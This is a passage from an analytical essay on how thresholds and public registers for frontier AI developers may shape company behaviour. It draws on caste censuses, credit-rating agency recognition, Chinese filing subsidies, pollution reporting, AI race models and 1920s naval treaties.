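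A small French manufacturer might stay close to 50 employees for many years, but an AI company whose revenue doubles every year would pass through the range in this example in about two weeks. Heavier duties would widen the range, but fast growth should still make bunching less common than it is in France.

Companies near the line are more likely to shift revenue than to refuse customers. A company heading for $510 million could delay $15 million of sales until January, but this would usually keep it below the line for only one year, since the delayed sales would count towards the next year's total. It could also sell through an independent partner that records the customers' payments as its own revenue. Moving sales to a subsidiary would not help, because the act includes affiliates.

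The December text would have prevented this kind of delay. It added up spending on all frontier models with no yearly reset, so a company that had passed $100 million would have stayed above the line. Under the final law, a developer whose revenue falls can leave the class.

### Withholding a model from a market

Leaving is the most drastic response and often the most expensive. To avoid New York's law, a company would have to develop and operate its frontier models elsewhere and stop offering them in the state. For a large developer, that would cost far more than filing a contact form and paying a share of DIGIT's expenses.

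Companies may withhold a model from a market when they expect heavier duties there or cannot predict them. In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute concerned data protection, so it is evidence that AI developers will withhold models from a large market, but not that a compute threshold would make them do so.

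The hedge fund data show how hard it can be to tell why a firm stays outside a registration rule. Most of the funds without an SEC filing belonged to foreign companies with few American investors. Some may have turned Americans away to avoid the rule, while others may never have looked for American customers.

### Why gradual duties and combined totals help

A threshold creates an incentive to stop when crossing it suddenly brings a large cost. Suppose a developer plans a run of size x, above a threshold T. Each unit of compute above the threshold is worth b to the developer, and the duties cost K in total. Ending the run at the threshold pays if:

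b × (x − T) < K

For example, if each extra 10^25 operations is worth $1 million and the duties cost $3 million, developers planning between 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations would do better to stop at 10^26. If the duties instead cost $200,000 for each 10^25 operations above the threshold, the extra operations would always be worth more than the duties on them, and no developer would have a reason to stop there.

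Legislators can get close to this by adding duties in small steps, so that each threshold matters less. A developer might file its name and contact details at 10^24 operations, its compute estimate at 10^25 and its test results at 10^26. Duties that continue for some time after a company crosses a line also help. The proposed American rule would have required reports for seven more quarters, so a company would have gained little by dropping below the threshold for one of them.

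Counting a company's models together removes the benefit of splitting training across several models. Three models of 5 × 10^25 operations would add up to 1.5 × 10^26, and a distilled model would count toward the total of the company that trained its parent. A company close to the combined threshold could stay under it only by training less overall. But 150 small models of 10^24 operations each would also add up to 1.5 × 10^26, so officials would still have to find out what the individual models can do.

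## Whether official categories harden into boundaries

French firms that stop hiring at 49 employees show that a legal threshold can change the size of a company. If categories also harden into boundaries, companies on either side of a line should grow less alike even in dealings the law doesn't cover. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI developers. Historians and political scientists have debated it longest over censuses, which sort whole populations by religion, race or caste.

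### Caste in the censuses of British India

Castes are hereditary groups in South Asia that traditionally determined whom people could marry and often what work they did. From the 1870s the British government of India took a census every ten years and assigned people to a caste and a religion.

The anthropologist Bernard Cohn argued in 1987 that this made both more fixed. Before, someone might have named a village, a trade, a sect or a small marriage group, depending on who asked. Census officials wanted one caste that fitted their list, and their published tables then gave every caste a size. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai and the historian Nicholas Dirks later developed the argument, which *Signs, the Census, and the Sanitation Labor Castes* describes as one major line of thinking about the census.

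Caste leaders could cite the census totals when they asked for government jobs, school places and political seats. *Caste, state, and society*, a review of the debate, credits the historians David Washbrook and Christopher Baker with an early account of this. They linked the census reports to the rise of caste associations, which formed large regional groups out of sub-castes that had previously stressed their separateness.

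The historian Sumit Guha replied in *The Politics of Identity and Enumeration in India c. 1600–1990* (2003) that both the counting and the identities were older than British rule. For example, *Cents, Sense, Census* (Peabody 2002) describes a count of households by caste in the main towns of Marwar, a kingdom in Rajasthan, between 1658 and 1664. By the eighteenth century many Indian states kept detailed caste counts and used them to set taxes and privileges, according to ThePrint's *The history of Indian caste censuses is the history of Indian statecraft*, which draws on a later book by Guha. Groups could also try to close themselves off without a census. Under the Mughal emperors, successful Rajput families in north India tried to turn "Rajput" from a status open to newcomers into a closed royal lineage.

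In the older counts, though, officials counted households, did not combine town and village figures, and in Marwar accepted that each place had its own ranking of castes. The British counted individuals and added them up across whole provinces. Guha's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that the British invented counting by caste, but weaker against the claim that a uniform list made the groups more rigid. Pritam Singh also disputes this second claim in *Numbers as a means to power* (2022).

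*Caste, state, and society* notes that few scholars now believe colonial officials simply invented caste. It is harder to settle how much the census contributed, because railways, the telegraph, new courts and reserved government posts arrived in the same period. India began a new census in April 2026 with a listing of houses, The Wire (2026) reports, and it is due to include the first full count of castes since 1931. The India Forum's *Can a Caste Census Cause Attrition of Caste?* cites Cohn to argue that such a count will slow the weakening of caste.

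### Ethnic counting and conflict across countries

Comparing many countries is one way to avoid the limits of studying a single country's history. Lieberman and Singh (2017), in *Census Enumeration and Group Conflict*, collected more than a thousand census questionnaires from over 150 countries, covering more than two centuries. They coded a country as counting ethnicity if its census sorted people by race, tribe or ethnic group, religion, language, caste or indigenous status.

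Their data for 1946 to 2005 contain 6,638 country-years (one country in one year). Some form of ethnic counting applied in 74 per cent. Religion was the most common category (48 per cent), followed by language (40 per cent) and tribe or ethnic group (27 per cent). The main measure is broad, since a country that asks only about language gets the same code as one that assigns everybody a race.

Lieberman and Singh compared this code with three measures of ethnic conflict. They allowed for differences in income, population, colonial history and political institutions, and tried seven ways of allowing for ethnic diversity and political exclusion. Their estimates convert into the following odds:

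| Measure of conflict | Period | Odds where the census counts ethnicity, compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Violent ethnic conflict in the country | 1990–1996 | About 7 to 9 times as high |
| Violence between communities, by decade | 1950–2000 | About 3 to 4 times as high |
| Start of a new ethnic war, by year | 1946–2005 | About 2 to 3 times as high |

New ethnic wars began in only 1.6 per cent of country-years. If a country that does not count ethnicity had a 0.7 per cent chance of such a war in a given year, an otherwise similar country that does count it would have a chance of about 1.5 to 2 per cent.

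In countries that counted ethnicity, the odds of having any ethnic groups that mattered in national politics were about three times as high as in countries that did not. This result is closer to the prediction about registers, and it would make sense if official categories gave politicians ready-made groups to appeal to.

Divided countries may be more likely to count ethnicity in the first place, which Lieberman and Singh call a "chicken-and-egg" problem. They concede that states cannot invent categories from nothing, but answer that diversity alone does not determine which divisions matter. Anthropological records of late nineteenth-century Africa identify over a thousand ethnic groups, and every present-day country on the map except Swaziland and Lesotho had some diversity. Yet modern datasets list several African countries with no politically relevant ethnic groups.

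Their controls for diversity reduce the problem but do not remove it. Most of these controls measure how many groups a country has and how large they are, not how hostile they are. A government that already fears a rebellious region has a good reason to count the people there, so the hostility could explain both the census question and a later war.

Comparing each country with itself over time removes any lasting differences between countries. Lieberman and Singh did this for the number of politically relevant groups, but the link with counting disappears when Russia, the Soviet Union and China are included. They leave these cases out of their main analysis as extreme outliers, because no other country has more than 20 such groups, and consider that version more reliable. They may be right, but one of their best safeguards against the chicken-and-egg problem then depends on their choice of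 which countries to include. Their results for conflict are more robust and hold when any single country or region is removed. The journal published a correction to the article in November 2017, so the exact figures need some caution.

Publishing the figures may matter as much as collecting them. Strand and Urdal (2014), in *Hear nothing, see nothing, say nothing*, found that countries that published census data on group identity had a lower risk of armed conflict if their political institutions were stable, and a higher risk if those institutions were unstable.

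### Land rights and declared caste in Punjab

A law in colonial Punjab provides better evidence of cause and effect, because it gave some castes a large benefit on a known date. In the late nineteenth century, officials worried that indebted farmers were losing their land to moneylenders. Punjab supplied many of the Indian army's soldiers, and the government feared a revolt. The Punjab Alienation of Land Act, in force from June 1901, created a list of "agricultural" castes, whose members could sell or mortgage land only to members of listed castes. These castes owned most of the farmland, so everyone else lost nearly all chance of buying any.

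The status soon became more valuable. From 1902 the government also used it to decide who could receive land beside the new irrigation canals, which turned six million acres of desert into farmland.

Cassan (2015), in *Identity-Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, followed 86 groups of castes through the censuses of 1881 to 1921. Before 1901 the agricultural castes grew more slowly than the others. Afterwards the difference in growth rates moved in their favour by about 8 percentage points a decade.

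That figure counts each person who switched as both a loss to one side and a gain to the other. The two sides were about the same size, so if 4 per cent of people in the non-agricultural castes declared a caste on the other side during a decade, their side would shrink by 4 per cent and the other would grow by 4 per cent, a change of 8 points. After two such decades, about 8 per cent of people in the non-agricultural castes would have switched. Cassan's estimate, which uses the actual populations, is 7.5 per cent by 1921, or about 656,000 people.

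Plague, malaria and influenza killed millions in these years and could have hit some castes harder than others. To check this, Cassan used the Princely States, parts of Punjab under local rulers where the act did not apply, as a comparison. These states faced the same epidemics but showed no similar change, and including the comparison raised the estimated effect to between 10 and 13 points. He also found that migration and differences in age could not explain the result.

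People had other ways around the act. Some castes lobbied to join the list, and some buyers paid a member of an agricultural caste to hold land for them. Cassan estimates that between 3.9 and 8.2 per cent of the land the government distributed went to people who had switched.

In Punjab, the boundary mattered far more after 1901, but people also crossed it more often, which complicates the idea of hardening. They crossed mainly into the group that received the benefit, and those who succeeded did so by treating the official list as what counted. Cassan notes that his data show people manipulating their declared caste, but cannot show whether they came to see themselves differently.

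### How recognition became an asset for credit-rating agencies

Companies have responded to valuable labels too. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1975 the SEC began to let securities brokers hold less capital against bonds rated highly by a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". It gave this status to the three leading agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

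The SEC did not define the term. Its staff decided on applicants one at a time, mainly by asking whether investors already relied on the applicant's ratings. This made it hard for new agencies to qualify, because they needed customers first and often could not attract them without the status.

Regulators of money-market funds, insurers and banks soon adopted the same label, using ratings from recognised agencies to limit what institutions could hold or set how much capital they needed. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls such ratings "regulatory licences", because a borrower might pay for one even if it gave investors no new information. According to the economist Lawrence White, the SEC recognised only four more agencies in the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to the original three by the end of 2000.

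Congress replaced this procedure in 2006 with open registration under published criteria, and the number of recognised agencies grew to ten within a few years. In 2010 it also ordered federal regulators to remove their references to credit ratings. But the three leading agencies still accounted for about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings more than a decade after the 2006 reform.

The SEC's label only partly explains the dominance of the largest credit rating agencies. They already led the market before 1975, and investors value a long record and ratings they can compare across thousands of bonds. Stronger evidence that the label was a barrier is that few newcomers gained recognition before 2006 and several registered soon after Congress changed the rules. The old procedure was closer to a licence than to registration, since officials could turn down an honest applicant.

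### When categories harden

These cases suggest four conditions that make hardening more likely. The most basic is that membership brings a legal benefit or burden. In Punjab the benefit was land, and for rating agencies it was business that their unrecognised competitors could not get. Power-sharing arrangements can have the same effect. *Consociationalism and the politics of the census* compares Bosnia and Herzegovina with Northern Ireland and finds some support for the idea that groups fight more over census results when a constitution reserves shares of power for named groups.

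In an earlier article, *The Institutional Origins of Ethnic Violence*, Lieberman and Singh (2012) argue that ethnic categories harden when a state uses them consistently in at least two institutions, such as the census, identity documents, school admissions or voting. People then have to choose between the official labels repeatedly, and find it harder to use a mixed label or change groups. If only one institution uses the categories, or if each uses different ones, people's identities should stay more flexible. The evidence comes from eleven countries in southern Africa, which Lieberman and Singh acknowledge are too few to show that the pattern holds everywhere. The rating agencies fit the pattern, since a label from one capital rule spread through much of financial regulation.

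For a category to harden into a boundary, outsiders also have to be able to see the label. A caste association could cite published totals in its campaigns, and a bond buyer could easily find out whether the SEC recognised an agency. Customers and competitors can't act on a confidential entry in a government file.

The last condition is that leaving the group is difficult. Some members may treat anyone who leaves as a traitor, and an official record may be hard to change. An old label can also outlast the law behind it. Lieberman and Singh expect a category a state has long used to lose importance only slowly after the state drops it, because organisations and memories remain.

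### How AI definitions have spread

American lawmakers have copied the definition of a frontier model several times. President Biden's order of October 2023 provisionally set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California's legislature reused that figure in 2024 in SB 1047, which covered models costing over $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

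New York adopted the same two tests in the final RAISE Act, and Illinois followed that model in SB 315. The provisional figure has now lasted almost two years longer than the federal order.

The European Union and China use different definitions. The EU's systemic-risk class starts at a tenth of this compute threshold and has no revenue test. China doesn't consider compute, and it separates filed models from the applications built on them.

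The table compares these categories with the two older cases.

| Category | What membership brings | Whether outsiders can see it | Who else uses it | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural caste in Punjab | Access to farmland and later to canal land | Yes | Officials distributing government land | Few people had a reason to |
| Recognised rating agency before 2006 | Ratings that count under financial rules | Yes | Regulators of funds, insurers and banks | Few agencies had a reason to |
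| Large frontier developer in New York | Registration, reports and a share of the office's costs | Yes, once the state publishes its list | California, with the same definition | Yearly revenue falls to $500 million or less |
| Systemic-risk model in the EU | Evaluations, risk assessment, security and incident reports | Not yet, because the required list does not appear to exist | No known use outside the AI Act | The provider persuades the Commission that the model does not qualify |
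| Filed service in China | Permission to serve the public, and customers who build on the model | Yes, through a list and a displayed number | Local offices that register applications | Withdraw the service |

New York's category brings mostly burdens, unlike the agricultural castes or the recognised agencies. The Punjab evidence therefore suggests that companies will avoid the label, at least until customers start to value it.

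The definition's spread from California to other states looks only partly like the repeated use that Lieberman and Singh describe, because the laws in which a developer meets it all have much the same purpose. The definition would matter more if different kinds of institution adopted it, for instance if insurers used it to set premiums, government departments to choose suppliers, or banks to decide on loans. There is no clear evidence of this yet. The gap between the American and European thresholds should also help keep the labels from hardening, because a developer can belong to one class and not the other.

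China's filed services meet more of the conditions. Applications built on a filed model go through a lighter procedure, so filing makes a model more attractive to other businesses, much as recognition made a rating agency more attractive to borrowers. Officials can also refuse a filing, as the SEC's staff could refuse recognition. But more than 1,200 services had completed national filing by the end of October 2026, so the barrier is far lower than the one that left only three recognized rating agencies.

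### Copied definitions and changed companies

When legislators copy a definition from another law, it shows that they found the definition convenient. New York's governor wanted her state's law to match California's, and a shared definition saves developers from working out which class they belong to in each state. The copying doesn't show that the definition changes how companies behave, since a company could be covered by all of these laws and change only its paperwork.

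There is very little evidence so far that the categories have changed how developers organise or see themselves. The laws are new, and no published study appears to have compared the same companies before and after they took effect.

The companies were also calling themselves "frontier" developers before any law used the term. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, three months before Biden's order. Guha's point about caste applies here, since the official category followed one already in use. If the same companies still see themselves as a separate group in 2030, New York's register will not be the obvious reason.

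Published safety frameworks are equally hard to interpret. California and New York now require large developers to publish them, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so by the end of 2023. It would be stronger evidence if a company with $200 million in revenue voluntarily adopted the full set of duties because its customers had come to expect them.

The rapid growth of application registrations in China does not clearly show that official categories are hardening into boundaries either. Companies may be building on filed models because the procedure for doing so is lighter, or because training a model is expensive and good ones are already available.

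Researchers will struggle to study AI companies the way Cassan studied castes in Punjab. He had 86 groups of castes, four decades of data and neighbouring states where the law did not apply. Few companies pass the American thresholds, and New York's law applies to any of them that offers a frontier model in the state, so there are hardly any companies to compare them with. Interviews and internal documents would probably reveal more, as they did for law schools. They could show, for example, whether a company created a safety department because of the law or renamed one it already had.

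If the Commission raises the European threshold after its review, researchers could see whether providers keep evaluating models that leave the systemic-risk class and whether customers still ask for the results.

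## Whether counting encourages rivalry among those counted

Social theorists also predict that organisations measured on a common scale will compete, as American law schools did once they were ranked. No official scale ranks AI developers yet, but local governments in China use the national filing totals to score their own cities.

### Chinese cities and their filing totals

Within three months of China's generative AI rules taking effect in August 2023, people had begun to compare places by how many registrations they had. On 25 October, Sun (2023) argued in a Shanghai newspaper that Xuhui, a district of the city, was among the national leaders in AI. As evidence, Sun reported that Xuhui had three of the first eight organisations to file a large model, and 14 of Shanghai's 21 entries on a separate list of algorithms that generate or alter media.

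According to Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), the city had over 200 filed models in early January, 30 per cent of the national total. It also had 147 registered applications. Together, the city's models and applications made up 35 per cent of all entries in the country.

Those percentages look too high. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives national totals of 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. The breakdown in the Beijing report adds up to 201 models, which is 27 per cent of 748, and the combined share is 29 per cent. Beijing may have divided a new local count by an older national one. It would still be ahead of Shanghai, for which Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026) records 150 filed services in mid-March and 157 by 3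 April.

The total is also a poor measure of how many models Beijing's companies have built from scratch, because developers made 109 of the 201 by fine-tuning a model that someone had already filed.

A much larger figure appears in international comparisons. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) reports that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models by July 2025. This is a count of releases, and a released model needs filing only if someone offers it as a public service in China. At the end of that year, national filings were still less than half that number. Other countries have no equivalent register, so China could not have used its filing total to claim a world lead.

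### Paying companies to file

Some local governments in China pay companies for completing a filing. Chongqing gives 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) to a company that completes its first national filing of a generative AI model, under a policy in force until the end of 2027 (Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *重庆市进一步推进软件和信息服务业“满天星”行动计划若干政策*, 2025). Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, offers up to 1 million yuan for a first filing, according to rules reprinted by the news site Laoyaoba.

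Haizhu also uses filing to decide who gets other subsidies. A company with a filed model can claim up to 60 per cent of the rent for a new subsidiary's offices, to a maximum of 800,000 yuan a year. A company can also qualify for a fund that covers up to half the cost of running or improving a model if it has either filed a model or has yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan. A small company with few customers therefore gains much more from filing than the one-off reward.

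Two more governments have published drafts for comment. Beijing Municipal Government's *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, a plan for an administrative centre on the edge of the capital, would pay up to 1 million yuan for a new filing if the model is in good use. Shangcheng District Government's *上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施（征求意见稿）*, from Hangzhou, would pay up to 500,000 yuan, depending on the company's testing and related costs. The Hangzhou draft gives companies less reason to file a model they don't need, because they would only get back money already spent.

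In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 register entries up to November 2025. She reports that dozens of cities offer rewards for registering models. She found that five provinces accounted for over 80 per cent of the models that companies developed or deployed, and she thinks competition between local governments helps explain the concentration. Richer places can pay more, so they attract more filings. She warns against treating the totals as a measure of innovation, since some companies may have moved to collect a subsidy.

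The register also leaves out many improvements to models. Qian notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models appear as a single entry, because companies rarely file again when they update a model. A city's count can therefore rise by ten when ten companies there fine-tune somebody else's model, but it doesn't rise when the city's best company greatly improves its own.

### Whether the register caused the competition

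Local governments were competing over AI before the register existed. Xuhui became Shanghai's first official AI cluster in 2017, six years before the filing rules, and won national recognition in 2019. Officials there also pay for filings in other fields. A September 2025 policy on the Shanghai Municipal Government's website offers 100,000 yuan for each blockchain service a company files, up to 500,000 yuan a year. Some districts seem to reward companies for joining almost any national list.

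Filings also rise for reasons unrelated to the rewards. Qian describes a surge in the months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, as companies rushed to use it or compete with it. Cities subsidise the underlying work too. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (July 2025) announced vouchers worth 1 billion yuan for computing, access to other companies' models, and data. These vouchers would probably lead to more filings even if nobody paid companies to file.

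The national total has been growing faster. Digital Policy Alert reports 48 new services for January and February (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 72 for March and April. The later totals imply about 120 for May and June, and slightly more in each of the next two periods. But a national rise can't show what effect local rewards had.

Shanghai's share is more informative, and it has barely moved. The city had 60 filed models at the end of 2024, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, or 20 per cent of the national total of 302. In March 2026 it had 150 out of roughly 800, or 19 per cent. If cities were trying to overtake each other, their efforts seem to have cancelled out.

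The most likely explanation is that the register added a new measure to an existing competition and drew some public money towards it. A better test, which nobody appears to have published, would compare the change in filings in Chongqing after its reward began with the change in similar cities that offered no reward.

Rewards may still help the national regulator. They give a company that could have delayed its filing a reason to file, and officials learn about a service they might have missed. New York instead charges registered developers to fund the office that supervises them.

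### Publishing pollution by plant

Competition over a published figure can serve the public when a better figure means less harm. The main American example is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law required manufacturers above a certain size to estimate how much of each of about 300 chemicals every plant released, but it set no limit on emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures for each plant.

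The first figures came out in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), the economist James Hamilton studied their effect on publicly traded companies. Journalists were more likely to write about the companies with higher emissions. Investors evidently learned something new from the figures, because on the day of publication, shares in the reporting companies did worse than the rest of the market would have predicted, and the average company lost $4.1 million in value.

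In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen tracked the later emissions of the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most when the figures appeared. These companies cut their reported releases by more than others in the same industries. The fall in share price may not be the whole explanation, since heavy polluters may have cheaper ways to cut, but the result is what one would expect if managers wanted to avoid another bad headline.

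Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half nationwide between 1988 and 1999. But the companies supplied these figures themselves, and the law let them use estimates instead of measurements, so a plant could improve its figure by changing how it estimated.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), by Scott de Marchi and Hamilton, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always go with similar falls in the monitor readings. It also tested the reported numbers against Benford's law, which holds that in many natural collections of figures about 30 per cent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants were not reporting accurately.

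An AI register could publish a figure that developers would want to lower, such as the number of serious incidents, but a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more. If one company investigates forty suspicious events and reports twelve incidents, while another investigates none and reports two, the careless company looks safer. The pollution figures had the same problem, and researchers could expose it only because the EPA ran its own monitors. Without an independent check, publishing incident counts would reward companies for not looking for incidents.

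Training compute is also a poor figure to publish because, unlike high pollution, high compute can bring prestige. Publishing it might therefore encourage the growth that worries a regulator. Economists and political scientists have modeled this kind of race.

### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016), contains the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.

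The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with no enmity therefore doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

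Armstrong and colleagues then work out how much safety each team will choose under three conditions:

- **No information.** Teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability.

The simplest case has two teams that know nothing. They are in the same position, so they choose the same safety s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the cost balance when:

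s × e ÷ μ = 1/2

With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, this gives s = 1, so neither team cuts corners and the risk of disaster is zero.

With the same numbers, but with each team knowing only its own capability, each team sets its safety at half that capability. A team with a capability of 2 takes full precautions because it expects to win, while a weak team takes large risks because it expects to lose otherwise. The overall risk is 1/3.

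With public information, the leading team must consider whether its rival will undercut it on safety. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can win by dropping its own just below 0.3. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk rises to 5/12.

The ranking of private and public information changes with the other two numbers, as the model's formulas show for two teams:

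| Enmity | Maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, teams differ less in capability, so taking risks is a more effective way to win. Weak teams that don't know their rival's strength then take very large risks, and publishing every team's capability makes the race safer.

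### Close rivals and distant ones

The averages don't show how much the result depends on the gap between the teams. In the first row of the table, for example, one team might have a capability of 1.6 and the other 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.7, and the stronger team wins with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If a public register then reveals both capabilities, the stronger team sees that its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80 per cent.

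If the weaker team's capability is 0.4 instead, the risk when capabilities are private is still 20 per cent. But publication reveals a lead of 1.2, so the stronger team can take every precaution and still win, and the risk falls to zero. With these numbers, publication makes the race more dangerous whenever the weaker team has more than half the stronger team's capability.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of competition between states, also finds that the gap between rivals affects risk-taking. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up.

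The no-information condition gives the best results in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but no register could create it, because a developer knows how many chips it has and how its last model performed. Armstrong and colleagues do point out that nobody in 2013 knew how hard AI would be to build. In practice, though, a government has to choose between something like the private condition and something like the public one.

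### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They give each side a probability of winning that depends on the difference between the scores and on a number m, called decisiveness:

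Probability of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, not enmity. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the threshold is a decisiveness of about 6, below which publishing capabilities reduces the risk.

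Luck makes cutting corners less worthwhile, especially between close rivals who know they are close. Without luck, the smallest extra effort would decide the race, so they give up safety for it. With luck, that effort only slightly improves the odds, so both take more precautions. When teams don't know each other's capabilities, a weak team still suspects that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks for longer.

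It is hard to say how decisive competition between AI developers is. Several companies sell similar models, and customers can switch between them, so a lead of a few weeks rarely decides the outcome. But Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that competition is highly decisive when a new technology is a further version of an existing one and everyone knows how effort turns into progress. Training ever larger models partly fits that description. A government that expects the first truly powerful AI to bring lasting military dominance will also see the race as far more decisive than a company competing for subscribers does.

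A register would show rivals the size of a lead but would not make the technology more predictable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formula to compare racing with a moratorium. Under this formula, a frontrunner with a lead of 1 would win 88 per cent of the time if technological uncertainty were 0.5, but 62 per cent if it were 2. Even with perfect figures about each side's chips, the frontrunner in the second case would be unsure of winning.

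Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing a dangerous system before the race is over. This makes every information condition more dangerous, because no side gets the full benefit of its own precautions. If two fully hostile rivals know nothing about their capabilities and contribute equally to the risk, each can choose half as much safety as it would if the loser couldn't cause a disaster. This case is closer to the AI incidents of 2026, several of which happened during testing.

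In both models, the level of secrecy is fixed from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy and make it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. If so, confidential filings alone would not keep developers cooperative, since the rivalry may come before the secrecy.

### The missile gap

The missile race of the late 1950s is a rough test of the claim that knowing a rival's strength can calm a race. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959.

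The United States began photographing Soviet territory from satellites in August 1960, and in 1961 intelligence officials sharply cut their estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the true figures as 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones, a gap in the United States' favour. Better counting had removed one of the main arguments for a crash programme.

The programme went on anyway, and the United States had about a thousand of these missiles by the mid-1960s. Some Air Force commanders had wanted many more, so the correction may have kept the total down, but by 1961 the government had already committed money and factories and made political promises. A register that corrects a false fear after two or three years may be too late to stop what the fear started.

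The Soviet reaction fits the models less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a rival that learns it is far behind will tend to compete less. In October 1961 the American government publicly announced that it was far ahead, and a year later Khrushchev was installing medium-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he was partly trying to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles.

Khrushchev's boasts also show the limits of self-reporting. A register that only recorded what each side declared would have seemed to confirm the missile gap. Photographs from cameras he did not control corrected the error. An AI developer could likewise exaggerate its training runs to discourage competitors if the entries were public and nobody checked them.

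Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the space race as a case where public information made things worse. President Eisenhower had treated the American satellite programme as a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried, suffered a failed launch in December, and put its first satellite into orbit in January. The researchers chose this case and three others to illustrate the four combinations of public or private information and small or large gaps, so the cases show that the mechanism is plausible but do not test it.

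### Battleships and cruisers

The race models leave out the choice of what to compete over, which the naval treaties of the 1920s can help test. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of five countries' largest warships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also required a country building a replacement to notify the others of the date it laid the keel and how heavy the ship would be.

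This worked for large warships. No country in the agreement began a new one for about ten years, except for two battleships that the treaty allowed Britain to build.

Cruisers, the next size down, got weaker rules. No cruiser could be heavier than 10,000 tons or carry guns wider than 8 inches, but a country could build as many as it liked. All five navies, including those that had been content with smaller cruisers, were soon building up to both limits. A conference in Geneva failed to settle the matter in 1927, and the three largest navies agreed on cruiser totals only in the London treaty of 1930.

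The treaty was only one cause. Britain needed cruisers to protect its trade, and the United States and Japan needed ships that could cross the Pacific. But each navy knew from the limit what size of ship its rivals were likely to build, and had money it could no longer spend on battleships. Some governments also understated the figures they reported. Japan declared its Myōkō-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, although the finished ships were well over that.

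Registration alone should have a weaker effect, because it does not stop a developer from building anything. The naval case would apply more closely if a government later used the register to cap training compute. Developers would then have the money and the motive to compete through methods the cap does not cover, and they might treat the cap as a target. Without a cap, competition would shift only if investors or customers paid attention to what the register made visible.

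### Public, delayed and confidential registers

An AI register could publish its figures at once, publish them after a delay, or keep them within government.

| | What rivals learn | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Each developer's current figures | Any entry, at once | Close rivals may cut precautions, and companies may improve the figure on paper |
| Delayed | Older figures | Past entries | Rivals can estimate what has happened since, and false fears last longer |
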